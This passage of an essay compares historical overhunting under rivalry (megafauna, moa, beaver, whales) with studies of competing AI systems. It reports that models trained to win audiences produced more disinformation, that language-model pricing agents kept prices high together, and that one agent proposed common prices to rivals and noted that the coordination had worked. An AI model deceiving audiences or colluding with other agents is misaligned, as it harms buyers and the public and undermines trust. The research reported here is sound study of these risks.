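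Sandom and colleagues divided the world into 229 regions and compared two explanations for the losses: how much the climate had changed between the coldest part of the last ice age and today, and how long the animals had lived alongside humans. Humans evolved in sub-Saharan Africa. In Europe and most of Asia, animals had met earlier kinds of human, such as Neanderthals, before our own species came. In Australia and the Americas, *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive.

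The history of human settlement alone accounted for 64% of the variation in large mammal losses between regions, and climate alone for 20%. The climate had changed by similar amounts in South America and Africa, but Uruguay lost 78% of its large mammals, while no region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13%. Climate made a difference only in Europe and Asia.

This is good evidence, but the three kinds of settlement history nearly coincide with groups of continents, so anything else that set Australia and the Americas apart would look like an effect of human arrival. Other kinds of evidence make another cause less likely. Most of the lost species had lived through earlier ice ages. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used genomes to estimate the past numbers of 139 large species that still exist.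 They found that 91% of these species declined, even though the loss of competitors might have let them multiply. The timing of the declines fits the spread of people better than it fits changes in climate.

The dispute continues mainly over North America, where people arrived at about the time the ice age ended. *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research* recounts that until the 1960s, most researchers blamed the warming climate, because they had little evidence that people and the lost animals had lived in the same places. Radiocarbon dates then showed that people had arrived early enough to hunt them. Researchers have since tried to reconstruct how the numbers of people and animals changed, and have reached different conclusions from the same data. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* blames both hunting and climate, while *Climate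 change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* finds a link only with climate.

Critics of the second analysis objected that nobody has an accurate measure of population for the crucial period between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) defended the analysis in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist*. But if the critics are right, the data cannot settle the question for either side.

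Others doubt that people killed enough animals to cause the extinctions, because archaeologists have found few places where hunters butchered them. Sandom and colleagues answer that such sites are no rarer than we should expect. Even light hunting can destroy a species that breeds slowly. Suppose a population of 10,000 mammoths could grow by at most 4% a year, and hunters killed 5% of them each year. The population would shrink by 1% a year, and after about 460 years only 100 mammoths would remain. Each generation of hunters would have seen only a gradual decline, and the number of hunters need not have risen as the mammoths declined.

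People were therefore probably the main cause of the losses worldwide, though climate may have mattered a good deal in some regions. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* says that no single factor is likely to explain the losses everywhere. In South America, *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* links the losses to human population growth and the spread of a new type of stone point.

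None of this evidence shows that competition among people made the losses worse. Extinctions were most severe where the first people had no earlier human species to compete with, and least severe in Africa, where human groups had competed for longest. But African animals had evolved alongside human hunters, and some of the more vulnerable species may have died out earlier, so this pattern doesn't show that rivalry protected them. Nobody knows how fiercely the first Americans competed for hunting grounds, so we can't infer from their history what a united people would have done.

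### The moa and the first forts

The timing is clearer in New Zealand because people reached it recently. *Vital evidence*, a study of radiocarbon dating there, puts the start of Polynesian settlement in the middle or late thirteenth century. Moa had disappeared from the North Island by the mid-fifteenth century and from the South Island soon afterwards. A simulation in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* suggests that people also spread faster across the North Island, which fits this order, but the paper describes the spread's role in the bird extinctions as poorly understood.

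The first fortified settlements appeared only at the end of the fifteenth century, after the moa had vanished from at least the North Island. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* dates the Māori saying "Dead as the moa" to between 1500 and 1650, and places the main period of fighting between tribes after that. If these dates are right, large-scale warfare wasn't needed to destroy the moa.

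However, groups can compete without building forts. Hunters may have expected a neighbouring group to eat any moa they spared. The loss of such an easy source of meat may also have made later groups more willing to fight over gardens and fishing places. In that case, the extinction would have helped cause the rivalry. But archaeologists don't yet know why the forts appeared.

### Beaver in the lands of the Hudson's Bay Company

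The fur trade is a better test, because clerks recorded how many pelts they bought and what they paid. European hatters made felt from the soft underfur of beaver. From 1670, the English Hudson's Bay Company bought pelts from Indigenous hunters and traders at posts around Hudson Bay. French traders competed with it in only some areas.

*Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis 1993) compares the areas that supplied three Hudson's Bay Company posts between 1700 and 1763. The French competed for furs around Fort Albany and York Factory, but not around Churchill. Beaver declined in all three areas, but hunters took more than the population could sustain only in the two with French competition.

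Nobody counted the beaver at the time, so Carlos and Lewis estimated their numbers from a standard model of population growth. If *X* is the number of beaver and *H* is the number that hunters kill in a year, the population changes by

Δ*X* = *aX* − *bX*² − *H*

Here *a* is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and *b* measures how much crowding slows it down. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and the area can support 100,000 beaver, which makes *b* 0.000003. Growth is greatest when there are 50,000 beaver. The population then adds 7,500 a year, so hunters can take 7,500 every year without reducing it.

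Until the 1730s, the beaver around Albany and York stayed near the level that allows the largest sustainable harvest. Later, according to Carlos and Lewis, their numbers fell to about half that level. In the example, half that level is 25,000 beaver, which add only 5,625 a year. If hunters still took 7,500 a year, they would kill the last beaver in the eighth year.

The company's reaction to its competitors helps to explain the fall. An index of what it paid for furs at Fort Albany stood at about 70 until 1731 and jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader la Vérendrye entered the area. Prices at York Factory jumped in 1738, the year he set up a post in that region. Hunters responded by bringing in more beaver, but only for a time. Fort Albany received nearly 23,000 pelts a year in 1748 and 1749, and 3,600 in 1770. York Factory's average fell from 34,300 a year in the early 1740s to 15,500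 in the 1760s.

Some of this decline might only reflect hunters selling their pelts to the French instead. But the catch at Fort Albany was still falling at the end of the 1760s, after Britain had conquered New France, although merchants in Montreal soon took over the French trade.

Prices rose partly because of competition and partly because beaver hats had become more popular. The price of a pelt in London rose from about 5 shillings around 1720 to more than 12 by the 1750s. The demand for hats cannot easily explain why Churchill was different, because the company sold Churchill's furs in Europe too. The comparison therefore supports the claim that rivalry made the hunting worse, but it covers only three areas, which may have differed in ways unrelated to the French.

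Carlos and Lewis also point to the hunters' property rules. Outsiders could not trap on another group's land for trade, but they could kill beaver there for food. This exception protected travellers from starvation, but it also meant that a hunter who left a beaver alive might never get its pelt, so higher prices gave each hunter a reason to kill the beaver first.

### How the company made a fur desert

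In 1821, the company merged with its main Canadian competitor, the North West Company, and became the only large buyer of furs across much of the continent. George Simpson, who managed the trade after the merger, tried to make it sustainable. According to Wishart's *Simpson, George (1787–1860)*, Simpson encouraged trappers to move between hunting grounds, spare beaver cubs and let populations recover. He suspended these measures where American traders competed strongly.

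Simpson went furthest in the Snake Country, a largely dry region that includes parts of present-day Idaho, Oregon and neighbouring states. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1818 that both countries' citizens could use it. The company expected to lose the region eventually and wanted to stop American trappers from crossing it to reach the rich beaver grounds of New Caledonia, now British Columbia. Simpson therefore ordered his trappers to remove the beaver so that the Americans would have no reason to come, which historians call the fur desert policy.

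Ott (1997) reports in *Clearing the country* that the company took about 35,000 beaver from the region between 1823 and 1841. An expedition brought back 4,500 in 1823–24, but the annual catch had dropped to 665 by 1834. Peter Skene Ogden, who led most of the early expeditions, wrote of streams that his trappers had "ruined".

The trappers worked through winter and spring, when fur was thickest but females were pregnant or nursing. Ott, in *"Ruining" the Rivers in the Snake Country*, quotes Ogden's report that his men had caught more than 50 females in a few days, each carrying about four young, or about 250 beaver counting the unborn. Ogden added that the company would do better to trap only in autumn if it did not hold the country "by so slight a tenure".

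New Caledonia is a useful comparison because the same company trapped the same species there and sold the pelts in the same market. Ott thinks clearing out the beaver would have made no sense there, where the company had excluded its competitors. The Snake Country case is stronger evidence about rivalry than the earlier figures from Hudson Bay, because Simpson and Ogden recorded their reasons. But it doesn't show that the Snake Country beaver would have survived without the company. American trappers also emptied streams there, simply for the pelts, and Indigenous trappers took some beaver as well.

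The fur desert shows that bystanders can also suffer from the opposed effects of rivalry, if one rival destroys something to keep it from another. The advertising companies in the earlier example competed for customers, and their gains and losses cancelled out. The fur company acted against its competitors by killing beaver, and the Americans' trapping added to this harm instead of cancelling it. An AI company might do the same by buying up a region's electricity only to stop a competitor from building there.

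Beaver dams slow streams, reduce erosion and create ponds where many species live. Ott thinks the number and variety of other species most likely declined after the beaver disappeared, though later grazing and farming added to the damage.

The agreement of 1818 may even have made things worse for the beaver. It reduced the risk of war by letting both sides use the country, but set no limit on how many animals they could take. In Critch's production web story, the agreement to divide up the Earth has the same flaw.

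### Whaling under a shared limit

Whaling fleets killed nearly three million whales during the twentieth century. Under a 1946 agreement, whaling countries limited their combined catch in the Antarctic, but the initial limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season was too high. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

Until 1962, no country had its own share of the Antarctic whaling limit. Each fleet raced to catch as many whales as possible before the combined catch reached the limit and the season closed. A crew that spared a blue whale left it for another fleet. By the early 1970s, less than 1% of the original Antarctic blue whale population remained.

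The legal catch limit let fleets kill more whales than births could replace, and it gave no special protection to the rarest species. Rivalry did not by itself raise the legal catch, because the same limit would have applied to a single fleet, but it made the limit harder to correct. Countries built faster and more powerful ships to win a larger share of the catch, and a lower limit would have left some of those ships idle. The Soviet Union also killed many whales that it did not report.

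The same countries eventually showed that rivals can restrain themselves. A general ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. A few countries continued to hunt, but many humpback populations have recovered well, though blue whales remain rare in the Antarctic. The ban was easier to accept because decades of decline had already made much of the industry unprofitable. If AI companies' combined use of water or land became harmful, governments might likewise find it easiest to agree on a limit once little was left to protect.

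### Land too dangerous to hunt

Rivalry can also protect animals by keeping hunters away. When Meriwether Lewis and William Clark crossed North America between 1804 and 1806, they saw great herds along the upper Missouri, including on land that warring peoples contested, and much less game farther west. A hunting party on contested land risked an attack, so people may have killed fewer animals there. The grasslands of the Missouri could also feed more large animals than the dry country to the west, so it is hard to say how much the warfare contributed.

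Conflict between two peoples could protect a large share of the game they hunt. Suppose they hunt until only 20% of the original game is left wherever they can hunt safely. If a third of the land is too dangerous for either people to hunt, all the game there survives, leaving about 47% of the original total. Peace would open that third to hunting and reduce the total to 20%.

Fear also held back the Hudson's Bay Company's trappers. Ott reports that near the Clark Fork River in present-day Montana, some refused to go farther because they feared the Piegan, a Blackfoot people. By 1831, one of the company's senior officers doubted that a party large enough to defend itself could still catch enough beaver to be worth sending. The beaver benefited from this danger, though few were left by then.

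The contested land and the fur desert both lay between rivals, but animals fared better on the contested land because each side made it dangerous for the other to hunt there. In the fur desert of the Snake Country, both sides could usually trap, and one of them gained by leaving no animals behind. Rival AI companies would therefore protect a river only if they kept each other from using its water.

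### Whether a monopolist would have spared the animals

In all these cases, people competed for the animals or for the land where they lived, so every group's hunting reduced the same populations. A monopolist would also have hunted, but it could have spared an animal and taken its offspring later without losing them to someone else.

How much this helps depends on how fast the animal breeds. Take the area with room for 100,000 beaver and suppose that one company controls it for good. When there are *X* beaver, leaving one more alive adds about *a* − 2*bX* beaver to the next year's growth. If the company could instead sell the pelt and earn 10% a year on the money, it would do best to leave beaver alive until

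0.3 − 0.000006*X* = 0.1

This gives a population of about 33,300 and a steady catch of about 6,700 a year. The company would keep fewer beaver than the number that would give the largest harvest, but it would have no reason to wipe them out.

An animal whose numbers could grow by at most 5% a year would be in much greater danger. Leaving one alive could never earn the company as much as killing it and investing the money at 10%. If the last animals were still cheap to catch, a monopolist interested only in profit would kill them all. Whales and mammoths are closer to this case than beaver are. Ending the competition between whaling countries might therefore have slowed the slaughter without saving the whales, unless the resulting monopolist valued living whales for some other reason or faced a legal limit.

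To have a reason to conserve, a monopolist must also expect to keep its monopoly. Ogden knew that autumn trapping would preserve the beaver, but a lasting population was worth little to a company that might soon lose the territory. An AI company with a brief lead could be in a similar position, and might act as if a competitor would get whatever it left behind.

The fur trade suggests that a secure monopoly helped protect the animals being hunted. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* concludes that fur-bearing animals suffered more while the Hudson's Bay Company competed with the North West Company, and that the company paid more attention to sustainability when it had no rival. According to Hammond (1988), in *Any Ordinary Degree of System*, the company hoped that conserving beaver would let it dominate the market. That plan failed when the market for beaver collapsed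 in the 1840s. The monopoly also harmed Indigenous hunters, who received less for their furs because they had only one buyer.

By the 1930s, beaver numbers around Hudson Bay were again very low. The governments of Canada and Quebec, the Hudson's Bay Company and Cree leaders created reserves in northern Quebec where only particular Cree bands could trap, within a quota. Canada's History's *A Lasting Legacy* reports that the population near Rupert House grew from a few animals to more than 13,000 by 1944. The recovery required an enforceable limit and hunters who could expect to benefit from leaving some beaver alive, but it did not require a single company to control the whole fur trade.

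### Animals that gained

Some animals multiplied because people wanted more of them. Livestock now far outweigh wild mammals, as Friederich and Boudry's figure for people and their domesticated animals implies. A farmer who keeps a cow alive also keeps her calves, so competition to sell beef leads farmers to raise more cattle, whereas competition to sell pelts led trappers to trap all the beavers in a stream.

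Cattle became more numerous but lost much of their independence, and their wild relatives did not increase in number. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survives only in its domesticated form, according to Svenning and colleagues.

Greater tolerance of wild animals has also helped some species recover, according to Svenning and colleagues. They report that Europe's beaver population has grown by more than 16,000% since the 1960s, and its wolf population by more than 1,800%. Many people became willing to give up some timber, crops and livestock so that the animals could return, even as European countries and companies continued to compete. Large mammals elsewhere have often fared worse, and about 47% of living mammal species weighing at least 10 kg are threatened with extinction.

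## How competing AI systems and their makers have affected third parties so far

Most of the direct evidence about competing AI systems comes from experiments in simulated shops, elections and social networks. Researchers can repeat these experiments with different numbers of rivals, which historians of the fur trade cannot do. The people affected are usually customers or audiences. They are less exposed than the seabirds of Christmas Island, because they can choose between the rivals and drop one that treats them badly. For people without that choice, such as households that share a power grid with data centres, the evidence consists of figures about companies.

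### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for the same product from its real description. Another language model played 20 customers with different biographies, who each picked a pitch and gave reasons. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. They did the same with campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The competition is therefore between two pieces of text, and the people at risk are their audience.

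The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After training with text feedback, these beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In the sales test, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

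Suppose two rival news accounts each publish 1,000 posts with the untrained model. About 33 of the 2,000 posts will contain disinformation. If both accounts switch to the trained model, neither gains an advantage, but the number rises to about 96. Their efforts to win readers from each other are the opposed component, and the extra disinformation is the common component.

The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the detailed results show that Llama gained those votes and Qwen produced the extra disinformation. Qwen gained only 2.4 percentage points from the same training. Llama's social media posts also became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou gave the simulated audience ages, incomes and education levels instead of biographies, misleading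 sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Simulated customers can't buy a watch case advertised as silicone and then find out that it isn't. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but not that buyers would return to a seller who had misled them. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can favour deception when people don't notice it, but it is weaker evidence about markets where they do.

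El and Zou's experiment is also weak evidence about the effects of rivalry itself. Both pitches came from the same model, and they didn't train a model for a seller without competitors. Such a seller would still want people to buy, so the same training might have made its pitches just as misleading.

### Pricing programs that stop undercutting each other

Sellers' pricing programs can harm buyers by competing too little. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, could arrive at high prices without being told to. The programs learned to respond to a price cut by charging low prices for several rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that companies had good reasons not to use such programs, which needed long and costly training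 and were easy for competitors to exploit.

Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Two copies of the model set prices for two firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed each copy to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the other firm.

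The incentives are easiest to see in numbers. In the simplest version, each product costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (1 + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)))

If each firm charges whatever is best for it given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47, and each earns about 22 per round. If both charge 1.93, each earns about 34. A firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.93 earns about 41, so both are tempted to undercut. But if the cut starts a price war that brings both prices down to 1.47, the firm earns 7 more for one round and then 12 less in every round of the war. Buyers are worse off at 1.93, where they pay 31% more and buy 73 units in total instead of 94.

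Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Under the instructions that stressed profit, the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower under the other set, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. To test whether worries about a price war kept prices up, they went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued from there, and prices rose substantially. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

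High prices of this kind are more like a deal between rivals than a joint side effect, even though the two firms exchange only prices. Other experiments resemble a deal even more closely. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market between them, much as the automated organisations in Critch's story divide the Earth. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business run by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that the coordination had worked.

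Such arrangements can be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the number and kind of sellers:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar models | 22% |
| Three similar models | 36% |
| Four similar models | 11% |
| Five similar models | 3% |
| Two models, one told to care only about immediate profit | 10% |
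| Two models, one with less data about past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Adding a third seller did not protect buyers, but adding a fourth and fifth did. Differences between the sellers usually helped too, except when the models differed only in size. In that case, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

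Whether language models keep prices high also depends on how companies use them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most older learning programs eventually drove prices down close to cost, though this could take millions of rounds. Language models that set one price per round and received a full list of past prices kept prices high. Models that received only a summary and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

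All these markets are simple. Buyers follow a formula, and new sellers can't enter when prices rise. There is some evidence from real markets, though. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms increased profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Those firms may have differed in other ways, so the pricing software did not necessarily cause the faster increase.

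More rivals, and more varied ones, can lower prices, but they don't reduce harms that grow with the number of rivals. Five sellers may charge less than two, but they may also use more electricity if each runs its own data centre.

### A shared preference for machine-written text

Language models increasingly help people choose what to buy, read or fund. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this puts people who write their own texts at a disadvantage. Five language models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then chose between a machine-written description and a human one of the same item. The rivals here are the models and the sellers who use them, and the third parties are sellers who write their own descriptions. These third parties compete for the same customers but have no part in the competition between models.

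The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

If each model mainly preferred its own writing, the preferences of rival models would partly cancel out. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using the original data. He split the share of choices that went to the machine-written text into four parts:

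share = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + own-model bonus

The last part applies only when a model judges its own text. On product descriptions, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a bonus of 1.3 percentage points. Over all three kinds of text, the bonus was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance and is unlikely to exceed about 4 points. The gap between how often models and people chose GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points. The preference that models share is therefore at least about ten times as large as any preference for their own text. A seller who writes her own descriptions gains little if her customers switch from one company's assistant to another's.

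The disadvantage is sometimes fair. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers 60% of the time. The models may have written better abstracts. The human judges were research assistants, not real customers, and Laurito and colleagues called this part of the work preliminary.

Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first, or second, regardless of who wrote it. In the runs that recorded this, the order typically decided about 40% of the items. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a preference. For example, if order decides 40% of the items and the models choose the machine-written text in 90% of the rest, they choose it in only 74% overall. A more serious limitation is that the models tested date from January 2025 or earlier,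 so newer ones might choose differently.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied how language models judge job applications. The results suggest that a model may prefer résumés it wrote itself to those written by people or by competing models, according to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*.

Competition between models could even out the advantage among applicants who use AI, but it wouldn't protect those who write their own résumés. Suppose half of all employers screen résumés with one model and half with another, and each model favours its own writing. Applicants who use either model would have an advantage with half the employers, while those who use neither wouldn't have an advantage with any.

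### The resources that AI companies use

The clearest third parties are people who buy nothing from AI companies but share electricity, water and a climate with them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, cites a McKinsey projection that worldwide demand for data-centre capacity will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030. AI could account for about 70% of the total. Companies may build less than McKinsey expects if there are too few customers or power stations.

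The figures for past emissions are more certain. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although it had made its operations more efficient and bought more renewable energy. Microsoft's 2023 report showed a 29% rise since 2020, which Schön and colleagues attribute largely to the expansion of its AI infrastructure. These totals cover everything the companies do, so AI is responsible for only part of each increase.

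Efficiency alone doesn't limit total electricity use. If a company halves the electricity it needs for each task but customers ask for three times as many tasks, it uses 50% more electricity. Greater efficiency can also help a company outbid households for electricity, as in the comparison with Tilman's algae.

Schön and colleagues count market pressure among the causes of AI's environmental risks, but their figures don't show how much it contributes. Rivals duplicate some work. If five companies each use the same amount of electricity to train similar models, together they use five times as much as a monopolist that trains one. But a monopolist would also need data centres to serve its customers. It might save electricity by charging more and serving fewer people, or it might have less reason to use electricity efficiently. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar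 regions or periods with different degrees of competition, as Carlos and Lewis did for beaver.

A company can also refuse to help customers harm others, but its refusal achieves less when they can use a competitor's model instead. For their experiment, El and Zou tried to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train some of its models further. OpenAI blocked training on election material, though they found no comparable restrictions for sales pitches or posts designed to attract attention. They could still train Qwen and Llama on elections because both are open-weights models, so OpenAI's restriction kept its own model out of the experiment but did not prevent the result.

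### How the findings compare with the natural cases

The four kinds of evidence match different parts of the analogy:

| Evidence | Who is affected | What can cancel out | What adds up | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to win an audience | Customers, voters and readers | Gains in popularity | Misleading claims | Cyanobacteria, whose waste came with their growth |
| High prices | Buyers | Price cuts that would take customers from a rival | Higher spending by buyers | European empires dividing up territory |
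| Preference for machine-written text | People who write for themselves | Each model's preference for its own text, if any | The preference for machine-written text in general | Zebra and quagga mussels |
| Growth of data centres | People who share resources with them | Efforts to win customers from competitors | Use of electricity and water | Algae that need the same phosphate |

The mussels are a good analogy for the preference for machine-written text. The water stayed clear when quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels, and people who write for themselves may likewise remain at a disadvantage when one assistant displaces another. Oxygen is a looser analogy for falsehoods in popular posts, because a cyanobacterium could not grow without releasing oxygen, whereas a model can write a popular post without a falsehood, as Llama's results show.

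Pricing is the AI case that least resembles the ecological ones, because sellers harm buyers by competing less, whereas the fur companies harmed beaver by competing harder. Evidence that AI systems can keep prices high together therefore supports the fear of a deal between rivals, but not the claim that competition itself harms bystanders.

The harms so far are also much easier to reverse than the extinction of the moa, since a company can replace a pricing program overnight. People still choose which systems to train, run and copy, so these experiments belong to the breeder scenario in the PNAS exchange. They show what can go wrong under that kind of control, but not how AI systems would behave if they spread without it.

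Research on wider harms from groups of AI systems has barely begun. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* as the first close study of such risks across society. It relies on scenarios, including one in which AI agents that trade electricity end up keeping prices high without agreeing to. None of the experiments on audiences, prices or text had AI systems compete for a resource that a third party needed. They also did not test whether one system would protect a third party from another, as *E. coli* protected the yeast, or compare rivals with a single system of the same total power.

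Researchers could use a simulated power grid to test how competition among AI systems affects third parties. They would fix the total computing power and the supply of electricity, then divide the computing power among one, two or ten AI systems that earn money by completing tasks. Households would need electricity but have nothing to sell to the systems. If the households ran short more often with ten systems than with one, competition would be part of the cause. If they ran short equally often, the amount of computing power would matter more than who controlled it. If they ran short less often, the rivals would have protected them, and researchers could remove one system at a time to find out which ones did.
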